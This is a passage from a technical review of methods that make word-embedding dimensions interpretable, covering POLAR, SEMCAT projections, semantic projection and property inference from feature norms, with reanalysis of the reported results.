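| SEMCAT score, lower ends | 12.9 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| Correlation with similarity ratings × 100 | 60.7 | 60.6 | 59.1 | 48.9 |
| Analogies about meaning, per cent | 79.9 | 79.1 | 78.1 | 73.3 |
| Analogies about grammar, per cent | 67.6 | 66.6 | 65.2 | 45.6 |
| Film reviews, per cent | 80.3 | 80.4 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

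The 2018 method scored 57.5 at the upper ends of the dimensions and 11.4 at the lower ends, and BiImp comes near 57.5 only at its strongest setting. The paper's conclusion that BiImp makes vectors readable without loss of performance holds for low values of k_w, and the main performance results are averages over values up to 0.2. At k_w = 1, readability is highest, but the score on grammatical analogies drops by 22 points. The score on film reviews again barely changes.

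The male–female dimension can be used to test whether a label matches what the dimension does. In a master's thesis, *Measuring and improving interpretability of word embeddings using lexical resources*, Şenel (2019) had already used the GloVe version to measure and reduce gender bias. With BiImp, the values of job titles on this dimension agreed with people's ratings of how stereotypically male or female the jobs are. They agreed more closely than the usual measure, which compares each word with the difference between "she" and "he".

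Deleting that dimension reduced the measured gender bias in the remaining vectors. In another experiment, a program guessed people's occupations from short biographies. With word2vec, its success rate differed between men and women by an average of 9.4 percentage points. An existing correction that removes a gender direction from every word cut the gap to 8.7 points, and the same correction on BiImp vectors cut it to 6.6. Accuracy fell from 71.7 to 69.7 per cent, about as much as with the correction alone. Deleting a labelled dimension tests its label causally, but these experiments tested only one of the 300 dimensions.

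### Fixing a single dimension in advance

A social scientist studying how a word's associations with gender changed over time needs only one concept, not 600. In *Interpretable Word Embeddings via Informative Priors*, Hurtado Bodell, Arvidsson and Magnusson (2019) assign a meaning to only one of the 100 dimensions. They use a probabilistic relative of word2vec in which every number in a vector has a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before the program reads any text. The prior is normally a bell curve centered on 0. On the gender dimension, they move the center to +1 for a few anchor words such as "man" and "father", and to −1 for others such as "woman" and "mother".

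In training, a bell-curve prior centred on 1 with variance γ works like an added penalty of

(x − 1)² / (2γ)

so this is a close cousin of the penalty g. The difference is that g always rewards a higher value, while the prior asks for one particular value. With γ at 0.000001, the setting in the main comparison, a value of 1.01 already costs 50 units, which practically nails the anchors in place.

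Hurtado Bodell and colleagues compared several priors. The strict prior also holds the anchors at 0 on every other dimension, which makes "brother" and "king" identical if both are anchors. The weak prior lets anchors vary freely on those dimensions. A truncated prior requires only that anchors have the right sign. The researchers could also hold neutral words such as "the" and "at" near zero. They tested whether words that had not served as anchors, including the 200 most common American first names, fell on the correct side of zero. Adding anchors helped the weak prior far more than the strict one.

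The method did as well as or better than subtracting the vectors of opposite words after training, except for gender in speeches from the US Congress. There the gender dimension put names like Madison and Jordan on the wrong side, because in Congress they usually refer to a founding father and a country. The full vectors classified the same names correctly, so some of the information about gender was in the 99 unnamed dimensions. Training one dimension to follow a concept doesn't remove the concept from the others, so a reader who looks only at the labelled dimension may miss part of it, and this could be true of every Roget dimension too.

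With a separate vector for each period, the method can also track how a word changes over time. In the Congress speeches, "September" became sharply more negative between 1999 and 2001, as did "Oklahoma" between 1993 and 1995, the year of the Oklahoma City bombing. Both changes begin before the attacks that caused them because the model smooths changes in each word's vector over time.

### Few direct successors

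Few studies seem to have continued this work directly, and none from 2025 or 2026 stands out for training static vectors to follow thesaurus categories. *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (2026) mentions a paper by Şenel and colleagues among methods whose dimensions often have unclear or very broad roles, and uses Binder's 65 rated features instead. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) argues for analysing vectors after training, and describes another approach in which a language model answers a fixed list of yes-or-no questions and each answer becomes a dimension. *iBERT* (2025) builds in structure during training by composing each word in a sentence from a few "sense vectors", but the model learns those senses rather than taking them from a thesaurus.

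The closest current equivalent is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained it to recognise more than 33,000 named concepts while it learned to predict text. As in the GloVe method, a second term in the training objective rewards agreement with the labels. The model makes its predictions from these concepts and an unlabelled channel for whatever they miss. Its average benchmark score was within about 10 per cent of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

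Madsen and colleagues found no existing concept list large enough for this, so a program extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into 33,000 concepts. Unlike Roget's categories, which apply to words, these concepts label passages of text, so a passage about Warsaw can have a label for Poland without any connection to good taste. This should avoid the confusion over "polish". However, no editor like Roget chose the concepts.

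## Translating finished word vectors into categories and pairs of opposites

Projecting GloVe onto the averages of Roget groups gave readable dimensions without retraining, but it ruined the similarities between words. Other methods also leave the trained vectors unchanged and add a readable layer afterwards, which suits people who download vectors and don't have the text to retrain them. The layer can be made of categories, such as "jobs" or "weapons", or scales between opposites, such as cold and hot.

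### A weighted sum for each category

For each of GloVe's 300 dimensions and 110 SEMCAT categories, Şenel and colleagues had a Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how far the category's words stand apart from the rest of the vocabulary. They used these distances as weights to translate word vectors into categories:

1. Standardise each dimension of the word vectors, so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
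2. Divide each category's weights by their total. Otherwise tightly clustered categories such as "metals", which have large distances on most dimensions, would get higher scores across the board.
3. Put a minus sign on a weight if the category's words have a lower average on that dimension than other words do. A distance is never negative, so it doesn't record the direction of a difference.
4. For each category, multiply the word's 300 standardised values by the 300 signed weights and add up the results.

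Each word then has 110 scores, each named after a SEMCAT category. The highest-scoring categories for "soldier" include jobs, people, pirate and weapons, although SEMCAT doesn't list the word in any of those four. The projection therefore captures relations that a SEMCAT lookup would miss.

A simpler choice of weights is the average vector of each category's words. Şenel and colleagues compared these averages with the distances by calculating both from a random 60 per cent of each category's words and checking how many of the other 40 per cent came near the top of the category's new dimension. They also tried keeping only the largest weights. With just 25 weights per category, the distances found more of the held-out words than the averages did with any number of weights, up to all 300. The averages also scored lower on SEMCAT readability, at 51.5 against 71.3 for the distances, though this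 score is circular for both methods.

The "jobs" category suggests why averaging does worse than the distance method. Its words have similar averages on dimensions 221 and 57, so the two dimensions get similar weights, although only dimension 57 distinguishes jobs from the rest of the vocabulary. Standardising the vectors before averaging would also fix this, but the published formulas standardise them only for the distance method, so some of that method's advantage may come from standardisation.

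The distance method has its own problem, because a weighted sum can give higher scores to high values or to low values, but not to values near the middle. On dimension 133, words for cars cluster tightly just below the general average. The tight clustering makes the weight fairly large, and the position below average makes it negative. A typical car word is about 0.11 standard deviations below the mean, so it gains 0.11 times the size of the weight. A word two standard deviations below the mean gains twice the size of the weight, although hardly any car words have values that low.

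### A network that recognises concepts

In *Neural Vector Conceptualization for Word Vector Space Interpretation*, Schwarzenberg, Raithel and Harbecke (2019) trained a neural network to score a word2vec vector from 0 to 1 on each of 637 concepts. The vector for "chair", for example, should score high on "furniture" and "seat".

The concepts come from the Microsoft Concept Graph, which has 5.38 million concepts and 12.5 million instances. Programs, not editors, compiled it by searching web text for phrases like "furniture such as chairs", so it is far larger than WordNet or Roget's Thesaurus but also includes whatever mistakes and odd groupings the programs picked up.

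To decide which concepts a word should activate, Schwarzenberg and colleagues used a score for how well an instance i represents a concept c:

rep(i, c) = P(c | i) × P(i | c)

The first factor is the share of the instance's mentions that fall under the concept, and the second is the share of the concept's mentions that are of this instance. Suppose a fifth of the mentions of "chair" are as furniture, and a twentieth of the mentions of furniture are of chairs. The score is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. For "thing", the first factor might also be 0.2, but chairs would be a tiny share of all things, perhaps 0.0001, so the score is 0.00002. A very narrow concept would also score low, because few mentions of "chair" would fall under it. The score therefore tends to be highest for concepts of middling generality, which psychologists call basic-level concepts. An example is "frog", which most people would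 call a wood frog, rather than "amphibian".

The researchers kept concepts with at least 100 sufficiently representative instances. They tested the network on a tenth of the data and counted a concept as recognised if its value was above 0.5. On average, 43 per cent of the concepts it assigned were correct, and it found only 16 per cent of those it should have. The F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.22 overall, but it varied enormously:

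| Concept | F1 | Test words |
|---|---|---|
| province | 0.81 | 36 |
| choreographer | 0.76 | 16 |
| district | 0.69 | 78 |
| artist | 0.44 | 70 |
| locality | 0.06 | 29 |
| location | 0 | 14 |
| salad | 0 | 9 |

Schwarzenberg and colleagues suggest that concepts with sharp boundaries are easier to learn. That fits "province" and "location", but they have no explanation for the failure on "salad" and other food concepts. Each concept also has about 524 times as many negative examples as positive ones, which biases a network toward low values.

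The 0.5 threshold excludes some of what the network learned. For "listening", a word it had not seen in training, no concept scored close to 0.5, but "sound", "stimulus" and "musical instrument" were among the highest. For "jealousy", the top ten included "emotion" and "feeling", but also "band", "song" and "novel", presumably because works with that title are mentioned on the web.

As a baseline, the researchers compared each word's vector with the vectors of the concept names. This gave many more concepts a substantial value than the network did. For "listening", these included "personality" and "filling", which the network turned off, along with "speaker" and "phone", which seem reasonable. After reading both lists, the researchers preferred the network's. They didn't train a linear model on the same labels, so it is unclear how much the network's ability to learn non-linear patterns helped.

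### Putting words on a scale

Categories don't record degrees well. A raven and a wren are both birds, but the raven is much larger. Psychologists have a standard tool for such comparisons called the semantic differential, which Charles Osgood and colleagues set out in 1957. People rate a word by marking one of seven spaces between two opposites, such as "cold" and "hot".

Word vectors allow a similar measurement. In *Semantic Projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) built a scale for size by subtracting each of the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of those for "large", "big" and "huge". They averaged the nine differences into one direction, d. An animal's position on the scale is the dot product v(animal) · d.

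Averaging matters because the nine differences aren't closely aligned. The cosine between each difference and the average of the other eight had a mean of only 0.53, an angle of nearly 60 degrees. For scales measuring different features, the corresponding cosine was 0.095.

The researchers applied this to GloVe with nine categories of words, such as animals, sports and cities, and 17 features, such as danger and cost. They compared the results with ratings from 25 people for each of 52 combinations of category and feature. The correlations ranged from −0.15, for cities by cost, to 0.94, for first names by gender. The median was 0.47, and 25 of the 52 were above 0.5. The raters did not fully agree with each other, and a typical person's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of the others.

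Both ends of the scale are necessary. Projecting onto only the "large, big, huge" end, or its equivalents for other features, lowered the median correlation to 0.18, and projecting onto only the opposite end gave 0. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026) uses the same kind of subtraction in models that link images to text, and explains that nearly all the vectors in such models share a large component, which subtracting one opposite from the other removes.

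### Solving for all the scales at once

Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, turn such scales into a complete replacement for a word's vector. They take many pairs of opposites, calculate one difference vector aᵢ for each, and look for the numbers eᵢ that rebuild the original vector v from them:

v = e₁a₁ + e₂a₂ + … + e_N a_N

The numbers e₁ to e_N form the new vector. If A is the matrix with one difference vector per row, the equation is Aᵀe = v, and the solution is e = (Aᵀ)⁺v, where ⁺ denotes the Moore–Penrose generalised inverse. This inverse gives the closest approximation when no exact solution exists, and the solution with the smallest sum of squares when there are many.

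Rebuilding a word's vector as a weighted sum of the scales is a change of basis, and the weights can be very different from the dot products when the scales overlap. Suppose the soft–hard scale is (1, 0), the kind–cruel scale is (0.8, 0.6), and a word's vector is (0, 1). The dot products are 0 and 0.6, so the word is neutral on the first scale. But rebuilding the vector takes 1.67 times the second scale, which adds 1.33 in the first position, and canceling that takes −1.33 times the first scale. The word now looks strongly soft, because its value on one scale depends on which other scales are in the set.

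Mathew and colleagues took the pairs from two existing collections of antonyms and removed duplicates, which left 1,468 different pairs. Some, such as fix–science, are not opposites in any ordinary sense. The five strongest scales for "phone" in word2vec are mobile–stationary, fix–science, ear–eye, solo–symphonic and dumb–philosophical.

Some results with all the pairs were:

| | word2vec | with POLAR | GloVe | with POLAR |
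|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of question, per cent correct | 95.4 | 95.8 | 96.2 | 96.4 |
| Sentiment of sentences, per cent | 81.6 | 82.1 | 80.8 | 81.8 |
| Noun phrases, per cent | 79.2 | 76.1 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| Analogies, per cent | 74.0 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 72.7 |
| SimLex-999, correlation | 0.442 | 0.433 | 0.374 | 0.455 |
| WordSim-353, correlation | 0.700 | 0.643 | 0.646 | 0.733 |

Mathew and colleagues conclude that POLAR adds interpretability without much loss of performance. For the classification tasks, this is close to what the algebra guarantees. With 1,468 scales for 300 dimensions, multiplying the new vector by Aᵀ recovers the old one exactly, so no information has gone and a classifier can learn to undo the change. The similarity scores are more informative, because cosines do change. With this many scales, the solution is

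eᵢ = aᵢ · (AᵀA)⁻¹v

which amounts to shrinking the directions that many pairs share and then taking ordinary dot products. That shrinking may be what helped GloVe. Mathew and colleagues didn't try 1,468 pairs of unrelated words, so the gains can't be credited to the choice of opposites.

They also tested smaller sets of scales, chosen at random, by how widely the vocabulary spreads along each scale, or by how little the scales overlap. The three methods gave similar results except with very few scales, and around 400 scales were enough for most tasks. The overlap formula selects for the lowest average dot product, so a scale pointing the opposite way to one already chosen would score better than one at right angles to it, even though a hot–cold scale adds nothing to a cold–hot one.

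The method breaks down near 300 scales, because with as many scales as dimensions there is generally only one solution, however extreme its values. If two scales are (1, 0) and (0.999, 0.045), rebuilding (0, 1) takes about −22 of the first and 22 of the second, and a tiny change in either scale would change both numbers greatly. Adding many more scales solves this, because the program can then choose among many solutions.

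Mathew and colleagues tested readability on 100 random words. For each word, they showed three people the five scales on which POLAR gave it the largest values, mixed with five random scales from the bottom half of the ranking, and asked them to pick the five that best described the word. The scale people chose most often was one of POLAR's five for 88 per cent of the words, against 50 per cent by chance. The top two were both POLAR's for 67 per cent, against 22 per cent by chance, and all five were POLAR's for 9 per cent, against 0.5 per cent by chance.

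This shows that POLAR's strongest scales are usually more relevant than its weak ones. It doesn't test whether POLAR puts a word on the correct side of a scale, or whether better scales were missing from the ten. For "unlock", the judges preferred fee–freebie and power–weakness, while POLAR's top five included curve–square and two nearly identical scales, foolish–intelligent and fool–smart.

### Separate scales for separate senses

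The word "right" can be the opposite of "left" or of "wrong", but a single static vector represents both senses. *SensePOLAR* (Engler, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to the language model BERT, in which a word's vector depends on the sentence.

WordNet lists over 6,000 pairs of opposite senses, and 1,763 of them have example sentences for both senses. The researchers ran these sentences through BERT and averaged the word's vectors for each sense. The difference between the average vectors of two opposite senses is a scale, and the rest of the algebra is the same as before. They also subtracted the average vector of all words, because BERT's vectors lie in a narrow cone and would otherwise be very similar to one another.

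The extra detail helps separate different senses of a word. For example, there are two scales from black to white, one for colour and one for ethnicity, and "coal" and "snow" are far apart on the first but neutral on the second. In another test, people saw a word's ten strongest scales and chose which of two senses it had. They were right about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. However, Engler and colleagues picked the words by hand.

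BERT's accuracy on standard tasks mostly changed by no more than a percentage point or two, as expected, since 1,763 scales are more than enough to rebuild a vector of 768 numbers. On finding answers in a text, the F1 score went from 93.15 to 93.12. The exceptions were tasks with few training examples, such as rating the similarity of sentences, where the correlation with human scores fell from 0.890 to 0.842. A classifier with 1,763 inputs probably needs more examples than one with 768.

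Some words are placed wrongly, such as "doctor", which is close to "guilty" on the innocent–guilty scale. Engler and colleagues think this is because stories about guilty doctors are more common than stories about innocent ones. It could also be a side effect of the change of basis, like the word that came out soft in the example above. Taking a plain dot product with the same scale would help distinguish the two explanations.

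### Correcting a scale with human ratings

When a scale fails, as with cities by cost, the words chosen for its ends may be at fault. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, keep the direction d obtained from opposites as a starting point and look for a new direction f that also fits people's ratings:

J = α Σᵢ (vᵢ · f − c yᵢ − b)² + (1 − α)(1 − cos(f, d))

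- yᵢ is the average human rating of word i, such as 4.9 out of 5 for how dangerous a tiger is.
- c and b convert ratings to the units of the vector space.
- The first term penalises words in the wrong position, and the second penalises moving away from d.
- α sets the balance between them. Low values worked best.

The full version also adds the opposites themselves as rated words, with ratings just beyond the most extreme real ones.

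The ratings alone aren't enough to find a reliable direction. Most categories have about 50 words, and a direction has 300 adjustable numbers, so some direction will fit any set of ratings. When Erk and Apidianaki shuffled the ratings among the words, a direction still fit them perfectly every time. On words held out from training, directions fitted to ratings alone put 54 per cent of pairs in the right order, barely better than guessing.

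On the same task with GloVe, the scales from opposites scored 64 per cent and the combined version scored 80. The gain was largest where the original scale was poor. Accuracy rose from 46 to 78 per cent for sports by speed, but stayed at 87 per cent for first names by gender. The method didn't help with scales for how formal or complex a word is, where accuracy on GloVe fell slightly.

The 80 per cent probably overstates the improvement. Most of the pairs consist of one held-out word and one training word. If the training words are already in the right order, a program that puts every held-out word exactly in the middle will order about 75 per cent of these pairs correctly without using any information about the held-out words. The original scales don't have this advantage, because they are built without the ratings.

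Erk and Apidianaki print two rankings that allow a stricter comparison using only held-out words. For 13 animals ranked by size, the original scale orders 49 of the 78 pairs correctly and the adjusted scale 64. For 21 items of clothing ranked by how wealthy they seem, the original scale orders 166 of 210 pairs correctly and the adjusted scale only 153, with "sweatshirt" moving from near the bottom to the upper half. Two lists are weak evidence, but they suggest that ratings sometimes improve a scale and sometimes just fit the words that people rated.

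### Scales that overlap

The named scales in a vector can overlap, so a word's scores on them are not necessarily independent facts. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) measured this overlap in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*. They built 32 scales, each from ten pairs of opposites, inside two Llama models and looked for the few directions that account for most of the variation among the scales. If the scales were at right angles to one another, any three directions would account for 9.4 per cent of the variation. The top three accounted for over 45 per cent in the smaller model and over 33 per cent in the larger.

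Because of this overlap, when the researchers pushed a word's representation along one scale, the model's answers about the word also shifted on other scales, roughly in proportion to each scale's cosine with the first. For example, pushing a word toward "beautiful" could also shift the model's answers toward "soft".

Human ratings overlap in much the same way, because people tend to call soft things kind and strong things big. Removing the overlap can therefore remove real associations. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between human ratings and 28 scales in the input vectors of language models. Whitening the space first, so that the words vary equally in every direction, lowered the average correlation by about 20 per cent. POLAR's change of basis also shrinks shared directions, so it may similarly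 weaken the match with human ratings on individual scales. Mathew and colleagues didn't compare words' positions with human ratings, so this remains untested.

### Scales and categories that don't fit the word

Many scales don't apply to a given word, but the calculation still gives the word a value on them, such as a size for a sport or a temperature for a first name. Grand and colleagues avoided most of these cases by asking 50 people which features they would use to describe each category, then dropping four combinations, including clothing by size, on which the raters hardly agreed. Users of the finished vectors have no such filter, so a value near zero might mean either that a word is in the middle of the scale or that the scale doesn't apply to it.

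Opposites are also poorly suited to expressing what kind of thing a word names. Scales between opposites can describe a raven as dark, fairly small and not very dangerous, but "bird" has no opposite, so no scale can identify the raven as a bird. Categories can do this directly if the list includes the right one. If it doesn't, the SEMCAT projection still scores the word on all 110 categories, and the closest ones score highest, even if a person would not have chosen them.

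## Predicting human-listed features from word vectors

Feature norms contain many of the facts that scales between opposites leave out. To make them, volunteers listed what kind of thing each word names, along with that thing's parts and uses. A model that could infer these features from a word's vector would translate the vector into statements that anyone can check. It would also extend the norms, which cover a few thousand words at most, to the whole vocabulary. Researchers call this task property inference. Many have taken success at it as evidence that the vectors contain knowledge of the features, but control experiments challenged that assumption in 2025.

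### Two tables and a bottleneck

Property inference needs two tables with one row for each word, covering the same words. The first table holds each word's vector, and the second holds its features, with one column per feature (2,526 for the McRae norms). Researchers train a model on most of the words to predict a word's features from its vector, then test it on the rest.

The usual model is partial least squares regression (PLSR). It looks for a direction in the word vectors and a pattern of features that vary together as strongly as possible across the training words. One such pair might separate animals from tools, with a positive weight for "has eyes" and a negative one for "has a handle". The procedure then looks for further pairs in what the first one left unexplained, and stops after k of them. Its prediction for a word is

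ŷ = ȳ + t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + … + t_k q_k

- ȳ is the average feature profile of the training words, which is the same for every prediction.
- tᵢ is the word's position on component i, calculated from its vector.
- qᵢ is the pattern of feature weights that belongs to component i.

Every prediction is therefore the average profile plus a mixture of k fixed patterns. A small k makes the predictions coarse, while a large k can make the model overfit its training words. Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction is not Explanation*, measured this on the McRae norms with the input vectors of the language model BERT. Raising k from 25 to 300 increased the score on training words from 0.33 to 0.79, but the score on new words fell from 0.25 to 0.24. They chose 25 and note that earlier studies often used 50 to 300.

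These scores are F1 scores for the ten features that the model ranks highest. If h of the ten are right and volunteers listed n features for the word, then

F1 = 2h / (10 + n)

McRae words have 13.4 features on average, so a score of 0.25 means that about three of the ten were right.

The main alternative to PLSR is a small neural network with one hidden layer. If that layer has k units, its bottleneck is as wide as PLSR's, and Herasimchyk and colleagues found that the two methods perform almost equally well once k is well chosen. The network scored 0.23 on McRae.

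*Feature2Vec* (Derby, Miller and Devereux, 2019) gives each feature a vector in the same space as the words. The method adapts word2vec's training task, using features in place of neighbouring words. It keeps pretrained GloVe vectors fixed and learns a vector for each feature, whose dot product with a word's vector should be high if volunteers listed the feature for that word and low if they didn't. For every real pair of word and feature, the program draws 20 random features to make false pairs, each with a twentieth of the real pair's weight. After training, one can rank all the features for any of GloVe's 685,000 words by their cosine with the word's vector.

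### Which features the models got right

Derby and colleagues tested Feature2Vec on the McRae norms and on CSLB, a similar set with 638 words and 2,725 features. For a word with K listed features, they took the model's top K and counted how many were on the list. These are the average percentages:

| | McRae, training words | McRae, new words | CSLB, training words | CSLB, new words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
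| PLSR, k = 50 | 49.5 | 31.7 | 50.6 | 40.3 |
| PLSR, k = 120 | 68.7 | 33.0 | 65.4 | 40.7 |
| Feature2Vec | 90.7 | 35.3 | 90.3 | 44.3 |

Feature2Vec had the best results throughout, but its lead on new words was only two to four percentage points, measured on a single split of each dataset. Its lead on training words came mostly from memorisation.

The scores probably understate how sensible the predictions were, because a true feature counts as an error if nobody mentioned it. For "kingfisher", a word held back from training, the top ten predictions were that it has wings, flies, has a beak, has feathers, is a bird, eats, has a tail, swims, has legs and lays eggs. These describe a bird well but don't distinguish a kingfisher from a duck. For "dragon", which is not in the norms, the predictions included "is an animal", "is dangerous" and "has claws", but also both "is big" and "is small".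 Derby and colleagues cite an experiment by Rubinstein and colleagues in which word vectors predicted categories, such as "is a fruit", better than attributes, such as "is red".

Binder's norms allow a more even comparison between kinds of feature, because people rated every word on all 65 scales. In *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features*, Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021) predicted these ratings from ten types of word vector using PLSR with k = 30. They trained the model 534 times, leaving out a different word each time, and calculated correlations per word and per feature. The correlation per word tests whether the predicted values for a word such as "dog" put the 65 features in the right order. The correlation per feature tests whether the predicted values for a feature such as Loud put the 534 words in the right order. They also checked how often a word's real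 ratings were among the ten closest to its predicted ones.

| | Correlation per word | Correlation per feature | Real ratings in the closest ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.76 | 0.69 | 58% |
| Skip-gram with grammatical contexts | 0.82 | 0.77 | 74% |
| BERT, averaged over 1,000 sentences | 0.82 | 0.77 | 76% |
| Random vectors | 0.20 | −0.01 | 1% |

The skip-gram version in the table counts grammatically linked words as neighbours, so "apple" might have the context "object of eat". It matched BERT on both correlations. BERT's averaged vectors also did well on much the same kinds of features as non-contextual vectors did, so Chersoni and colleagues suggest that the real advantage of contextual models is distinguishing a word's uses in different sentences.

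Cognition, social features, causes and taste had the highest correlations, while space, time and bodily sensation had lower ones. Chersoni and colleagues attribute this to the vectors being learned only from text, whereas people also learn about textures and distances from experience. But the division is not clean. Colour, shape and movement were among the best predicted visual features, but the vectors didn't seem to distinguish brightness from darkness. Loud, Music and Speech were predicted very well, Fast much better than Slow, and negative emotions better than positive ones. Predictions were also worse for words that name properties than for words that name things.

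Chersoni and colleagues also used the predicted features to explain classifiers' mistakes. A classifier for animal-sound verbs missed "keen", which as a verb means to wail. The features predicted from the vector for "keen" included Cognition, Social and Pleasant, which fit the far more common adjective. Across 26 such classification tasks, classifiers using the better static vectors were more accurate when the predicted features separated the two classes more clearly, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.78.

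### One word in two sentences

A feature model trained on whole words can also take as input the vector of a word in a particular sentence. Chronis and colleagues did this with BERT. They collected up to 200 uses of each word, grouped the vectors into five clusters, and trained the model to predict the word's listed features from each cluster. The norms don't describe words in sentences, so the training data had no information about how features should change with context.

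BERT was hardly better than GloVe at predicting the McRae features of whole words, with a precision of 0.34 compared with 0.33. To test the model on sentences, Chronis and colleagues took about a million pairs of uses of the same noun and compared the similarity of the predicted features with how close the two senses are in WordNet. The correlation was 0.41 for McRae features, 0.42 for Buchanan and 0.30 for Binder. BERT's raw vectors also reached 0.41, so translating them into McRae or Buchanan features kept the information about senses without adding to it.

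A more direct test used the 20 ambiguous words that have separate entries in the McRae norms, such as "hose" for water and "hose" for leggings. The best models, trained without those words, predicted the right entry's features with a precision of 0.50 on McRae. That is higher than the usual scores for whole words, although the two figures are not directly comparable. The test would be more informative if it also included the precision for the wrong entry.

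The method predicted sensible McRae features for some senses of "fire" but not for others. For gunfire, the most distinctive features were "a weapon", "used for killing" and "made of metal". For fires that people cook on, they included "found in kitchens", "requires gas" and "an appliance". Chronis and colleagues note that these two senses have near-synonyms in the norms, such as "gun" and "oven", but destructive fires have none. The distinctive features for destructive fires were "different colors", "a mammal", "made of paper", "made of cement" and "explodes". The Buchanan and Binder features, which cover abstract words, gave more sensible results for this sense, such as "destroy" and Fearful.

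Chronis and colleagues also used the method to study grammar. They swapped the subject and object in 486 sentences, turning "a chambermaid stuck her head around the corner" into "a head stuck her chambermaid around the corner". The same noun had higher predicted values for features such as Human, Body and Biomotion (movement like that of a living thing) when it was the subject. A classifier using only the Binder features could tell subjects from objects 80 per cent of the time in the natural sentences and 73 per cent in the swapped ones. The researchers caution that with this kind of method, one can't be certain which effects come from BERT and which from the model trained to predict features from its vectors.

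### Predicting features that mean nothing

Herasimchyk and colleagues set out to find how high the scores can go when the features carry no meaning. They repeated the standard experiment with BERT's input vectors, which don't depend on the sentence, and then changed the tables:

- For an upper bound, they replaced the BERT vectors with the features themselves, so that the model had to predict each table from an exact copy of it.
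- For random features, they gave each word as many features as it had before, but chose them at random.
- For random numbers, they filled every cell of the table with noise.
- For random hypernyms, they replaced only the general terms in the McRae norms. "Raven" might lose "bird", "animal" and "scavenger" and gain "fruit", "musical instrument" and "building".
- For word length, they replaced every value with the difference in length between the word and the name of the feature. "Raven" has five letters and "Communication" has 13, so the value is 8.

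The results with PLSR, as F1 scores for McRae and Buchanan and as rank correlations for Binder, were:

| | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real features | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Real features, predicted from themselves | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Random features | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Random features, predicted from themselves | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Random numbers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
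| Random numbers, predicted from themselves | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Random hypernyms | 0.23 | – | – |
| Word length | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Word length, predicted from itself | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that the method's limits, rather than knowledge in the vectors, largely determine the scores. Even with perfect information, the method scores only 0.27 on McRae. Random features are partly predictable, false hypernyms make little difference, and a meaningless quantity does nearly as well as the real Binder ratings. Three of the four researchers and a new colleague repeated the argument in *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026), where they blame sparsity, the low rank of the models and the clustering of the data. They also say that shuffled features score nearly the same as real ones, which is hard to reconcile with scores of 0.10 and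 0.25 respectively.

### Checking the controls

The ceiling of 0.27 is surprisingly low for a model that receives the answers as input. Copying ten of a typical word's 13.4 features would score about 0.85. Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute the low ceiling to sparsity, since 67 per cent of the McRae features belong to a single word, and no model can learn a feature that is absent from its training data. But those features account for only about 1,700 of the 7,259 listed word-feature pairs. A typical word still has ten features that also belong to other words, which is enough to fill the top ten.

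The bottleneck is a more likely cause. With k at 25, all predictions are mixtures of 25 patterns, far too few to copy 2,526 separate features. The random numbers on Binder can be used to check this explanation because they have no structure. That table has 62 columns (Herasimchyk and colleagues dropped three features with missing values), and k was 20. Reducing 62 unrelated numbers to 20 components should preserve a correlation of about √(20/62), or 0.57, and the measured value was 0.52. With 62 components, the model could have copied the numbers exactly.

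On McRae, the model also has to learn about thousands of features from fewer than 500 training words, so adding components might not bring the score close to 0.85. Herasimchyk and colleagues don't report self-prediction with a larger k, which would show how much each problem contributes. Either way, 0.27 is a limit of this model at this setting, so a low score, such as 0.18 on Buchanan, can't show that the vectors lack the features. High scores are less affected, since BERT's vectors scored nearly as high as the true features did through the same bottleneck.

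The F1 score of 0.10 for random features can't reflect anything about the individual words, because a new word's random features have no connection with its vector. It is also too high to be pure luck. If every feature were equally likely, ten guesses would contain 0.05 correct features on average, for an F1 score of about 0.005. The random draw probably assigned common features more often than rare ones, so a model could reach 0.10 by listing the same ten common features for every word. If so, about 0.10 of the 0.25 scored with real features may also come from listing common features, and only the rest depends on the vectors.

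The scores for random numbers are probably 0.01 because of how the formula works. When every cell is full, all 2,526 features may count as listed. Ten correct guesses out of ten would then score 20/2,536, or 0.008, which rounds to 0.01. That would be the highest possible score, so it wouldn't show that the predictions had failed. It would also explain why predicting the random numbers from themselves did no better.

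The result of the hypernym experiment depends on how many of the features are hypernyms, and Herasimchyk and colleagues give the number only for "raven", which has three. If three were typical, hypernyms would make up 22 per cent of the features. If a model found hypernyms as often as other features and then lost them all, its score would fall from 0.25 to about 0.19. If words had one hypernym on average, the same calculation would give 0.23, which is the reported score. For comparison, *Visualizing the Obvious* (2022) counts 1,592 McRae pairs, 22 per cent of the total, in which the feature is an adjective such as "fluffy".

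An average over all features could also hide a loss, because when "bird" drops out of the top ten, a true feature such as "has feathers" may take its place. The average therefore can't show whether the model learned the hypernyms. Scoring the true and false hypernyms separately would show this.

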